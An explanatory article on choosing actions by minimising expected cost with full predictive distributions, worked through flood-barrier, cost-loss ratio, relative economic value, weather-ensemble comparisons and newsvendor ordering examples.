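# Using full predictive distributions to minimise expected cost in operational decisions

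## Point forecasts, predictive distributions and expected cost

Expected-cost minimisation is a method for choosing an action while its outcome is still uncertain. For example, a flood-barrier operator must decide whether to close the barrier hours before the water peaks, a shopkeeper orders stock before customers arrive, and a wind-farm operator promises power to the grid before knowing how strong the wind will be. The method needs a probability for each possible outcome and a cost for each action under each outcome. It selects the action with the lowest average cost, weighting each outcome by its probability.

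Probabilistic forecasts are routine in some fields. Weather centres produce them every day, and in 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery cited the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report and risk forecasts for financial portfolios as other examples. Elsewhere a single number is still the norm. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) attributed this to market mechanisms, reporting requirements and tradition, among other things.

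### The terms

A point forecast, which meteorologists also call a deterministic forecast, is a single predicted value ("the river will peak at 2.4 metres") or a plain yes or no ("no flood tomorrow"). A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) define a probabilistic forecast this way in *Probabilistic forecasting*. A climatological forecast gives the long-run frequency of an event, whatever today's conditions. If a river has risen above 4 metres on 1% of past days, the climatological forecast of a flood is 1% both in a dry August and in the middle of a storm.

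A forecaster who starts from a distribution but must give a point forecast, a single number, may report the distribution's mean, its median or another quantile, which is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people usually ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without saying what "best" means. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore report different numbers, and the user may not know whether a given number is a mean, a median or another quantile.

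### The rule

The classical form of the decision problem, which Gneiting also sets out, has four ingredients: the possible outcomes, a probability distribution over them, the available actions, and a function that gives the cost of each action under each outcome. Write a for the action, y for the outcome, p(y) for the probability of that outcome and c(a, y) for the cost. The expected cost of an action is its cost averaged over all outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability:

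expected cost of a = Σ p(y) × c(a, y), summed over every outcome y

The rule is to choose the Bayes act, the action a with the smallest expected cost. For a continuous quantity, the expected cost is an integral rather than a sum.

The predictive distribution p(y) should reflect what the forecaster knows today. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with older optimisation models that used one fixed distribution whatever the day's conditions, which sometimes led to worse decisions. The cost function c(a, y) depends on the user, so a farmer, a port and a power company can use the same published distribution with their own costs.

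The cost function is often hard to write down. Losses may include human suffering, which someone has to express as a number before expected cost can be calculated. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather decisions with an explicit cost function, found none and constructed their own. They suspected that many real cost functions are too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. Minimising expected cost also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average cost and not about how widely costs vary.

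### One day at the barrier

Suppose tomorrow's forecast gives the river a 70% chance of peaking at 2 metres, a 26% chance of 3 metres and a 4% chance of 5 metres. Water above 4 metres causes 1,000,000 of damage unless the operator has closed the barrier. Closing it costs 20,000 and stops the flood completely.

| River level | Probability | Cost if the barrier stays open | Cost if the operator closes it |
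|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 70% | 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 m | 26% | 0 | 20,000 |
| 5 m | 4% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected cost | | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The operator should close the barrier, even though the closure will probably be unnecessary. Over a hundred days like this one, closing every time would cost 2 million, while never closing would cost about 4 million.

An operator with only a point forecast would leave the barrier open. The mean level is 0.70 × 2 + 0.26 × 3 + 0.04 × 5 = 2.38 metres, and the median and most likely level are both 2 metres, all well below the 4 metres at which damage starts. The 98% quantile, 5 metres, would have led the operator to close the barrier. But a forecaster would have to know the operator's costs to choose that quantile, because closing the barrier pays for itself only when the chance of a flood exceeds 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

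The climatological forecast fails in a different way. It allows for a 1% chance of flooding each day, but the expected damage is then only 10,000 (1% of 1,000,000), which is less than the 20,000 cost of closing. An operator who relies on it leaves the barrier open tomorrow and every other day. The 1% is accurate as a long-run figure, but the risk can vary from day to day. Suppose a quarter of all days carry a 4% risk and the rest carry none, which still gives floods on 1% of days overall. Over a hundred days, never closing costs 1,000,000 on average and always closing costs 2,000,000. Closing only on the 25 risky days costs 500,000, but the climatological forecast cannot identify those days.

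Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a note in the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), compare the same three ways of deciding whether to protect against an event. The user can protect when a single forecast shows the event, always or never protect depending on the event's long-run frequency, or protect when the event's probability times the loss exceeds the cost of protection. They call the third method "generally superior".

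The method is the same when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose the operator could also lay sandbags, which cost 5,000 and halve the damage. The expected cost would be 5,000 + 0.04 × 500,000 = 25,000, slightly worse than closing the barrier and much better than doing nothing. If the barrier were out for repairs, sandbags would be the right choice, but an operator with only the point forecast would have no reason to consider them.

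All this assumes that the 4% probability is correct. If the river rises above 4 metres on only 1 in 100 days with this forecast, each closure costs 20,000 and prevents an average loss of only 10,000. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies.

### The cost of the average is not the average cost

The mean failed in the barrier example because the cost is not linear in the water level. With the barrier open, the cost at the average level of 2.38 metres is zero, while the average cost is 40,000. If damage instead rose linearly at 10,000 per metre, the damage at the mean level and the average damage over the three outcomes would both be 23,800. Sadana and colleagues treat problems whose cost is linear in the uncertain quantity as a special class, in which a forecaster needs to estimate only the mean. When the cost is not linear, the cost of the average outcome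 generally differs from the average cost.

When the cost curve bends steadily upwards, the average cost is at least as high as the cost at the average outcome, a result called Jensen's inequality. A cost estimate based on the mean can therefore be too low but never too high. When the cost jumps at a damage threshold, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. For example, if the river has a 70% chance of being at 5 metres and a 30% chance of being at 2 metres, the mean is 4.1 metres. This is above the threshold, so a planner who looked only at the mean would expect the full 1,000,000 of damage, when the average is 700,000.

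*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2000), a newspaper article, gave the problem its popular name and a business example. A product manager expects demand for a new microchip to fall between 50,000 and 150,000 units. The boss asks for one number, is given the average of 100,000, builds a plant of that capacity and reports an expected profit of $10 million. Even if the forecast of average demand is correct, the average profit will be less than $10 million, because lower demand cuts the profit and higher demand cannot raise it once the plant is full. If demand were equally likely to be low, middling or high, and low demand halved the profit, the average profit would be about $8.3 million.

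A wind farm's output at the average wind speed can be much higher than its average output. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) uses a power curve for an offshore farm in which output rises with wind speed up to 15 metres per second, stays flat to about 22, then drops to zero because operators shut the turbines down for safety. If speeds of 18 and 24 metres per second are equally likely, the average is 21, at which the farm runs at full power. But its average output is only half of full power, because it produces nothing at 24.

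Two options can have the same point forecast but different expected costs. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026) point out in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* that retailers face this when they choose a carrier for a parcel. Suppose one carrier always delivers on the promised day, and another is a day early half the time and a day late the other half. Their mean delivery dates are the same, but if a late parcel costs 10 and an early one costs 1, the second carrier costs 5.50 more per parcel on average.

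### Where the distributions come from

The simplest source of a predictive distribution is a count of past outcomes, which gives the climatological forecast. A forecaster can improve on it by counting only the days that resemble today. One method in the survey by Sadana and colleagues gives each of the k most similar past cases a probability of 1/k. Another grows many decision trees on past data and gives more weight to the cases that the trees sort into the same group as today's. Deciding which cases are similar is hard, and Otero and Demeulemeester (2026), in *Contextual stochastic optimization using learned feature representations*, use a machine-learning model to do it. In a test on real electricity-dispatch data, the model's weights improved an already very effective method that used past forecast errors.

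A model's past errors can also supply a predictive distribution. Suppose a river model predicts a level of 2.4 metres for tomorrow, and a hydrologist has kept its errors from 100 earlier days. Adding each error to 2.4 gives 100 possible levels, each with probability 1/100. If the river was more than 1.6 metres above the prediction on 4 of those days, the distribution gives a 4% probability of a level above 4 metres. Much of the method's appeal is that it works with any model that issues a point forecast.

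A forecaster can build a predictive distribution by adding a model's past errors to its point forecast. These errors should come from cases the model has not seen, because its errors on its training data are too small. The simplest version also gives every prediction the same spread. Ye and colleagues address this by drawing errors only from past cases with a similar predicted value. They compared predictive distributions in a simulation of orders at the retailer JD.com, keeping the decision procedure the same. Grouping errors this way cut mean total cost by 6.7% compared with the original forecast. A classifier that assigned a probability to each possible delivery day, corrected against observed frequencies, cut it by 7.1%. The original forecast was also a distribution, so the quality of the distribution affects cost too.

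Quantile regression estimates chosen quantiles directly, without first producing a point forecast. It does this by penalising overestimates and underestimates unequally during fitting. For the 98% quantile, an estimate one metre too low counts 49 times as heavily as one a metre too high, which pushes the fitted curve up until about 2% of outcomes lie above it. Fitting several quantiles this way approximates the whole distribution.

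Weather centres mostly use ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, describes a typical ensemble as 20 to 50 simulations, and its own system also makes small random changes to the model. The share of simulations that contain an event, such as a flood or a frost, serves as the probability of that event. Ensembles used to run alongside one main deterministic forecast. By 2025, ECMWF was phasing out its main deterministic forecast, and the Met Office planned to do the same in 2026, according to Mylne (2025), a Met Office scientist.

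Generative machine-learning models are the newest source of predictive distributions. They learn from past data to produce random samples of what could happen next. Some turn random noise into samples in one pass, while diffusion models remove the noise step by step to leave a plausible outcome. ArchesWeatherGen, the diffusion model that Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to generate a possible state 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, it runs again on its own output. ECMWF runs a machine-learning ensemble operationally for the medium range. By December 2026 it was also using a second model for experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that this model's probabilistic forecasts are as skilful as those of the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six.

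### Averaging over samples

Ensembles, past errors and generative models all give the decision-maker a list of possible outcomes instead of a formula for p(y). That makes the expected cost easier to compute. With M equally likely samples y₁ to y_M:

expected cost of a ≈ (1/M) × [c(a, y₁) + c(a, y₂) + … + c(a, y_M)]

The expected cost of each action can be estimated by averaging its cost over the samples, and the actions can then be compared. If a 50-member ensemble has 35 members at 2 metres, 13 at 3 metres and 2 at 5 metres, leaving the barrier open costs 2 × 1,000,000 / 50 = 40,000 on average, the same as before. The cost function can be as irregular as needed, because the calculation evaluates it one outcome at a time.

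The order of the steps matters because an operator who averages the 50 river levels before looking up the damage gets 2.38 metres and no flood. This reduces the ensemble to a point forecast, so the money spent on the other 49 simulations brings very little benefit.

Small samples are a problem when the costly outcome is rare. Even if every ensemble member is a fair draw from the correct distribution, an event with a 4% chance will be missing from all 50 members about 13% of the time, and from all 20 members of a smaller ensemble about 44% of the time. When the flood is missing, the estimated average cost of leaving the barrier open is zero. With 1,000 samples, around 40 would include the flood, give or take about six, and the operator would almost always see that closing the barrier has the lower expected cost.

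## Yes-or-no decisions and the cost–loss ratio

The barrier operator's main choice is whether to close the barrier, and the only outcome that matters is whether the river floods. Many other decisions have this form. A road authority decides whether to send out its gritting lorries, and a fruit grower decides whether to protect the blossom from frost. Such a user needs only the probability p of the harmful event from the predictive distribution, and the user's costs reduce to one number, the cost–loss ratio.

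### The threshold

In the simplest version, protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and it prevents all the damage. Without protection, the user loses L if the event happens.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Take all the days with the same forecast probability p. Protecting on those days costs C every time. Not protecting costs L on a fraction p of them and nothing on the others, which averages pL. Protecting is cheaper when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

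protect when p > C/L

The barrier's ratio is 0.02, the 2% threshold from the earlier example. Suppose a port outside the barrier would also lose 1,000,000 in a flood, but would have to spend 300,000 to move its stock to safety, so its ratio is 0.3. On a day with a 10% chance of a flood, the operator should close the barrier and the port should leave its stock where it is. A forecaster who could only issue "flood" or "no flood" would lead one of them to the wrong decision.

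Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost–loss model to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather ensemble, credits Thompson (1952).

The few ratios that researchers have estimated for real users are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All these users should act even when the event is unlikely. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should cover the crop at a 5% chance of rain, although nearly any forecaster who had to choose between rain and no rain would forecast a dry day. The estimates date from 1962 to 2001, and Richardson notes that little is known about the costs and losses of most users.

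### A thousand days at the barrier

The rule's value is easier to judge over many days. Suppose the barrier operator receives one of three possible forecasts each day for 1,000 days, and that the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies.

| Forecast probability of a flood | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 880 | 0 |
| 4% | 100 | 4 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 |

There are 10 floods, so the long-run frequency is 1%. An unprotected flood still costs 1,000,000. The next table gives the total cost over the 1,000 days, in millions, for three possible costs of closing the barrier. An operator who relies on climatology either closes the barrier every day or never closes it, whichever is cheaper in the long run. An operator with perfect forecasts closes the barrier only on the 10 flood days.

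| Cost of one closure | C/L | Climatology | Probabilities | Perfect forecasts | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

When a closure costs 20,000, the operator closes on all 120 days when the chance of a flood is 4% or 30%. These closures cost 2.4 million and prevent every flood. An operator relying on climatology never closes, as before, and pays for all 10 floods.

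At 200,000 a closure, only the 20 days at 30% are above the threshold. The operator spends 4 million on closures and loses another 4 million in the four floods that come on 4% days. At 500,000, no forecast reaches the 50% threshold, so the operator never closes and the forecasts make no difference. The forecasts are equally good in all three rows, but they are worth 7.6 million to one operator and nothing to another.

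### Relative economic value

The last column measures this benefit on a common scale. It divides the saving from using the forecasts by the saving from perfect forecasts, with climatology as the starting point for both. With E for the average expense per day:

V = (E climatology − E forecast) / (E climatology − E perfect)

For the operator who pays 20,000 per closure, V = (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 0.2) = 0.78. A value of 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect ones, 0 means they are no better than climatology, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore them.

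The three expenses follow from the cost table. Let o be the long-run frequency of the event. Always protecting costs C a day and never protecting costs oL a day on average, so the climatological expense is the smaller of C and oL. With perfect forecasts, the user protects only when the event is coming, which costs oC on average. For a yes-or-no forecast, let a be the fraction of days with a hit (the event was forecast and happened), b the fraction with a false alarm and c the fraction with a miss. The user pays C for every hit and false alarm and L for every miss, so the forecast expense is (a + b)C + cL.

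Richardson rewrites V in terms of two standard measures of forecast quality. The hit rate H is the share of events that were forecast. The false alarm rate F is the share of event-free days on which the event was forecast. Writing α for C/L:

V = [min(α, o) − F(1 − o)α + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

So V depends on the quality of the forecasts (H and F), the frequency of the event (o) and the user's costs (α), and accuracy alone doesn't determine what a forecast is worth to a particular user. The formula also works for probability forecasts, because a user who acts above a threshold turns them into yes-or-no forecasts with their own H and F. When the operator closes on all 120 risky days, H is 1, because no flood comes on the other 880. F is 0.11, because the operator closes needlessly on 110 of the 990 days without a flood.

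For a yes-or-no forecast, V is always highest when C/L equals the event's frequency, where it equals H − F. At that ratio, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so climatology is least useful as a guide. For the barrier, this happens when a closure costs 10,000. Closing on the 120 risky days then costs 1.2 million instead of 10 million, and V is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

V is a fraction, so it can be high even when there is little money to save. If a closure cost only 1,000, V would still be 0.89, but the saving would be 0.88 million instead of 8.8 million. At that price, an operator without forecasts would close the barrier every day, and the forecasts would instead save money by identifying the 880 days when it could safely stay open.

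### Murphy's result

In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy compared climatological, categorical (yes-or-no) and probabilistic forecasts in the cost–loss model. He found that perfectly calibrated probabilistic forecasts are worth at least as much as the other two kinds to every user, whatever their cost–loss ratio.

Probabilities let users choose their own threshold for acting. On days with forecast probability q, protecting costs C and not protecting costs qL on average, so a user who has the probabilities can take the cheaper option for each value of q. A user relying on climatology takes the same action every day, and a yes-or-no forecast applies a threshold that someone else has chosen. Both can at best match the cheaper option for every value of q.

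Suppose forecasters turn the probabilities in the barrier record into flood warnings. A cautious forecaster warns on all 120 days with any risk, and a stricter one warns only on the 20 days with a 30% risk. The table gives the relative economic value of each forecaster's warnings to an operator who closes the barrier on every warning.

| Cost of one closure | Warnings on 20 days | Warnings on 120 days | Probabilities |
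|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200,000 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | −0.80 | −10 | 0 |

Each operator who can benefit at all would do as well with one of the two sets of warnings as with the probabilities, but the right set differs between operators. With probabilities, each operator can make that choice without telling the forecaster anything.

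A yes-or-no forecast helps only users in the middle range of cost–loss ratios. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, explain this with two farmers in a district where frost comes on 20% of nights. Protection costs both farmers the same, but one has a far more valuable and delicate crop, so that farmer's ratio is 0.05 and the other's is 0.9. Suppose frost follows 80% of frost forecasts and 10% of forecasts of no frost. The forecast would then never change either farmer's decision. The farmer at 0.05 should protect every night, because even after a forecast of no frost the 10% risk is above the 5% threshold. The farmer at 0.9 should never protect, because even after a forecast of frost the 80% risk is below the 90% threshold.

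By the same argument, a yes-or-no forecast has positive value for exactly those users whose C/L is above the share of "no" forecasts followed by the event and below the share of "yes" forecasts followed by it. For the warnings on 20 days, floods follow 4 of the 980 days without a warning and 6 of the 20 days with one, so the warnings help users with ratios between about 0.004 and 0.3.

Murphy's result has two conditions, one of which is that the probabilities are reliable. If they are not, a user who acts at C/L is using the wrong threshold, and climatology or a yes-or-no forecast may do better. Forecasters can often correct this by relabelling the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an event that happens only 40% of the times when half the ensemble members contain it. A forecaster with enough past cases can issue a probability of 40% on such days instead of 50%.

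The second condition is that the two kinds of forecast contain the same information. The argument applies to a yes-or-no forecast made from the probabilities, whereas a single forecast from a better model can beat reliable but vague probabilities. A weather centre with limited computing power therefore needs measurements to choose between one detailed simulation and many coarser ones.

### Measured value curves

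Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction for April to June 1999. One detailed forecast took about as much computing as an ensemble of 14 coarser ones. The forecasts were of pressure patterns about 5 kilometres up, divided into ten equally common categories, so each event had a frequency of 10%. At 24 hours ahead, the single detailed forecast was worth more to users with cost–loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the ensemble was worth more to everyone else. At some point between three and five days ahead, the ensemble became better for virtually all users.

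The test slightly favoured the single forecasts. The researchers corrected the ensemble's probabilities with data from an earlier month, as a forecaster would have to, but corrected the single forecasts perfectly, using data from the test period itself. Most of the ensemble's advantage came from the number of thresholds it offered. Five days ahead, the single forecasts' hit and false alarm rates were only slightly worse than the ensemble could achieve at a similar threshold. But users of the ensemble could choose how many of its 14 members had to predict the event before they acted.

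A forecaster could also get several thresholds from a single forecast by adding its past errors to it, as in the river example earlier. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Atger, which found that ECMWF's ensemble still beat this method at lead times of about three days or more. They attribute this advantage mainly to the ensemble's ability to distinguish days when the weather is hard to predict from days when it is easy, which simple past-error methods cannot do.

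At ECMWF, Richardson measured the value of five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single forecast gave users with cost–loss ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. It had no value for users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2, and every real user Richardson lists has a ratio below 0.2. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to all users, and it helped users across a much wider range of ratios.

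That advantage depended on each user choosing a suitable threshold. Richardson also plotted the ensemble's value when all users acted at the same threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%, and each threshold benefited only some users. An office that receives probabilities and acts whenever they exceed 50% therefore loses much of their value.

By 2014 ECMWF's single forecast had a much finer resolution than its ensemble, but Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern. They compared forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe that summer, four and six days ahead. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost–loss ratio, and the single forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios. Adding a spread based on past errors improved the single forecast, but the ensemble remained better.

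AI weather models now produce both single forecasts and ensembles, so researchers can compare the two without running compute-heavy physics simulations. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) started from Aardvark Weather, an AI system that turns raw observations directly into a single forecast. They added random variation to the step that estimates the current state of the atmosphere and to the step that moves it forward in time, then briefly retrained the system. Seven variations of the first step, each followed by seven of the second, gave an ensemble of 49 forecasts.

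They tested both versions on 337 forecasts from 2018. The events were unusually high or low values of temperature, wind and pressure, each occurring about 10% of the time. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with cost–loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. By the rule for yes-or-no forecasts above, the single forecast's range implies that the event followed roughly 56% of its "yes" forecasts and 6% of its "no" forecasts. Users who would act at a 3% risk could not benefit from the single forecast, because they would protect every day whatever it predicted.

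The gap in peak value grew with lead time. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's best value for any user had fallen to 0.07, while the ensemble's was still 0.32.

Some of this gain came from better forecasting in general, as retraining also cut the error of the average forecast by 11%. Results from weather stations help to separate this effect from the benefit of using probabilities. At about 30 stations in the Pacific, the ensemble's average temperature forecast was up to 13% less accurate than the old single forecast two to four days ahead. The ensemble still had the higher peak value there, so its probabilities were more useful to decision-makers than the old single forecast.

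The ensemble did less well on wind. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, its peak value was 0.34, against 0.23 for the single forecast. The ensemble helped users with cost–loss ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the single forecast helped those with ratios from 0.08 to 0.28. A few users with higher ratios would therefore have been better off with the single forecast, possibly because the ensemble's spread at the stations was slightly too narrow, which makes its high probabilities too high. Neither forecast of strong winds had any value at lead times of seven days or more.

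The new ensemble also performed worse than ECMWF's operational one. Its error on a standard score for whole distributions was 71% larger one day ahead and 9–17% larger by day ten. The comparison does not measure the value of switching from a good operational ensemble, but it gives a fair idea of what a user gains when a single-forecast system becomes an ensemble. Almeida and colleagues also cite published results in which *GenCast*, an AI ensemble, had greater economic value than the leading physics-based one.

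An ensemble that contains little information has little value, as a comparison of rain forecasts found. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, tested a Microsoft AI system that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images, using an ensemble of only four members. They compared it with a single-forecast AI model and two other four-member ensembles, one from an earlier AI system and one that extrapolates the movement of existing rain. For rain heavier than 16 or 32 mm an hour in the United States, all three alternatives had a value close to zero at four and six hours ahead, while the new system kept a positive value over a broad range of cost–loss ratios.

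One of their cases was the storm that killed 30 people around Beijing in July 2025. Within about three hours, the part of the system that makes a single prediction had lost all skill at forecasting rain above 64 mm an hour. By the sixth hour it predicted only a faint patch of rain. The four ensemble members still predicted intense rain, but in different places. For a user with a low cost–loss ratio, heavy rain in one of the four members is reason enough to prepare.

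Such value curves are usually somewhat optimistic, because researchers often pick each user's best threshold after seeing the results. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, calls the result potential value. A real user must choose a threshold from past data and apply it to new forecasts, and will do worse if conditions change or the past sample is too small. Richardson's ensemble curves and those of Wang and colleagues show potential value. Almeida and colleagues used a stricter test, in which every user acted when the share of ensemble members predicting the event reached C/L. Zhu and colleagues' test was also close to real use.

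Wang and colleagues also selected 4,000 test cases per region to emphasise severe rain, so these events were more frequent in their sample than in ordinary weather. All these studies calculated what users with assumed cost–loss ratios would have saved, and none recorded what real users spent.

### Losses that vary and protection that is incomplete

The simple model assumes that C and L are fixed, protection is complete, each day is separate from the next and the user is risk-neutral.

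In practice, higher floods do more damage. Suppose water at 4.2 metres would do 200,000 of damage and water at 6 metres would do 3,000,000. A 4% chance of the lower flood gives an expected loss of 8,000, which is less than the 20,000 cost of closing the barrier, so the operator should leave it open. A 1% chance of the higher flood gives an expected loss of 30,000, so the operator should close it. No single probability threshold for "a flood" gives the right decision in both cases, and the operator has to return to the general expected-cost rule.

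The cost of protection can vary too. A closure costs more on a day when ships are waiting to pass. The operator can account for this simply by using that day's C in the same calculation.

When protection can prevent only part of the loss, the threshold becomes C divided by the preventable part. Zhu and colleagues split the loss into preventable and unpreventable parts. The user suffers the unpreventable part whether or not they protect, so it doesn't affect the decision. It also cancels out of relative economic value, because it adds the same amount to the expense under climatology, the forecast and perfect information.

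The sandbags in the earlier example cost 5,000 and halve the damage of 1,000,000, so the probability threshold for laying them is 5,000 / 500,000 = 1%. An operator who divided by the full loss would get 0.5% and lay sandbags too often.

With both sandbags and the barrier available, the operator needs two thresholds. The expected cost of using sandbags is 5,000 plus half the expected damage, or 5,000 + 500,000p, and closing the barrier costs 20,000. These are equal at p = 3%. The operator should do nothing below 1%, lay sandbags between 1% and 3%, and close the barrier above 3%. The cheaper alternative raises the threshold for closing from 2% to 3%.

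A more general formula covers any decision with two actions and two outcomes. Let W be the extra cost of acting when the event does not happen, and S the saving from acting when it does. The user should act when

p > W / (W + S)

In the simple model, acting wastes C if the event does not happen and saves L − C if it does, so the threshold is C / (C + (L − C)) = C/L. This way of calculating the threshold is useful when a false alarm and a successful warning have different costs.

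### False alarms and repeated events

False alarms can have costs that the simple model leaves out. Over the 1,000 days at the barrier, the operator who closes on every risky day makes 110 needless closures and 10 useful ones. In the simple model this is the right policy. But suppose each needless closure also damaged public confidence, and the operator valued that damage at 30,000. The waste W would rise from 20,000 to 50,000, the saving S would stay at 980,000, and the threshold would rise from 2% to about 4.9%. The operator should then leave the barrier open on the days with a 4% risk and accept four floods. Including the penalties, closing on all 120 risky days would cost 5.7 million, while closing only on the 20 days with a 30% risk would cost about 4.8 million.

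A fixed penalty for false alarms is still too simple, because the harm each one does depends on how many came before it. Residents who have just left their homes unnecessarily are less likely to leave next time. Losses can also depend on recent events, since a second flood may do more damage if it arrives before the defences are repaired. If that raised the loss from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, the barrier's threshold would fall from 2% to 1% until the repairs were finished.

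*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a World Bank working paper by Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), adds two penalties to relative economic value, one for losses that compound when damaging events come close together and one for users' declining trust after repeated false alarms. It also varies the cost–loss ratio to represent places with different prevention costs and vulnerability. The paper uses this method to compare two ECMWF systems, the high-resolution physics-based forecast and the AI-based AIFS, in cities exposed to weather hazards.

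Which system was better depended on the cost of protection relative to the possible loss. In some cities in southern Europe, the physics-based forecast detected more of the events, so it was better when protection was cheap. AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection was more expensive.

In the barrier record, warning on 120 days instead of 20 adds 100 warnings, 4 of which are followed by floods. The additional warnings reduce an operator's total cost if its C/L is below 4/100, or 0.04, and increase it if its C/L is higher. In general, the system that warns more often is better for users whose C/L is below the share of its additional warnings that come true.

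Olivetti and colleagues found that a forecast's value depended strongly on the assumed penalties, compounding losses and prevention costs. Changing these assumptions often substantially altered the conclusions that a comparison of forecast accuracy alone would support. Their work is therefore better evidence that the simple model can rank two forecasts wrongly than evidence of either forecast's value in a particular city. To apply it, a city would need its own estimates of how quickly residents lose trust and how much worse a second disaster would be.

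The right threshold changes as trust and vulnerability change. An operator might act at a probability of 2% in an ordinary week, 1% after a flood has damaged the defences and 5% after a run of false alarms. An operator with reliable probabilities can make each change without a new forecast, whereas one with only a yes-or-no forecast would have to switch to a different forecasting system or ask the forecaster to warn at a different level of risk.

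## Decisions about how much to order or promise

The barrier operator chose between a few actions, and only whether the river would flood mattered. A shopkeeper ordering sandwiches or a wind farm promising energy to the grid has to choose a quantity. The outcome is also a quantity, and the cost grows with the gap between the choice and the outcome. In the simplest version of this problem, the best choice is a quantile of the predictive distribution, and the user's costs determine which quantile.

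### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor buys the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and every customer who finds none left is a lost sale. The mathematics seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold to meet unpredictable withdrawals. Arrow, Harris and Marschak gave the problem its modern form in 1951. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s also called it the Christmas tree problem, because trees are hard to sell after Christmas.

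The newsvendor problem uses two costs: cu, the cost of being one unit short, and co, the cost of having one unit left over. For example, a shop might buy sandwiches for 1 each, sell them for 5, and throw away any that remain at closing time. Each missed sale loses a profit of 4, so cu = 4. Each leftover sandwich wastes 1, so co = 1.

Suppose the shopkeeper has decided on q sandwiches and is considering one more. If demand turns out to be higher than q, the extra sandwich sells and saves cu. If not, it wastes co. It is worth ordering as long as

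P(demand > q) × cu > P(demand ≤ q) × co

As q grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so the shopkeeper should stop when the two are equal. With F(q) for the probability that demand is q or less, this gives

F(q) = cu / (cu + co)

The best order is therefore the quantile of demand at the level cu / (cu + co), the critical quantile. For the sandwiches, it is the 80% quantile.

This is the threshold rule for yes-or-no decisions, applied to one sandwich at a time. The shopkeeper should order the next one when the chance of selling it exceeds co / (cu + co), or 20%. Smet (2011), in *Economic value of GLAMEPS-LAEF over Belgium*, a set of slides on weather forecasts, relates the rule to the cost–loss ratio. If each unit of provision costs C and each unit of shortage loses L, the user should choose the amount that the outcome has a C/L chance of exceeding. Here C is 1 and L is 5,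 so C/L is also 20%.

The rule assumes that each product is separate, costs rise in proportion to the shortage or surplus, and nothing carries over to the next day. A shop selling tins can keep the leftovers, so co is only the cost of storing them. If storage costs 0.05 a tin and a missed sale still costs 4, the shop should stock up to the 99% quantile of demand.

### The sandwich order

Suppose demand has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected cost of an order is 4 times the average number of units short plus the average number left over, so the best order is the 80% quantile of demand. That quantile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at 100 + 0.84 × 20 = 116.8.

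| Order | Average number short | Average number left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
| 110 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 29.8 |
| 116.8 (the 80% quantile) | 2.2 | 19.1 | 28.0 |
| 130 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 32.9 |

A shopkeeper who orders the mean pays 11.9 a day more than necessary, even though the forecast of average demand is correct. The best order leaves 19 sandwiches unsold on an average day, because each sandwich thrown away costs a quarter as much as a missed sale.

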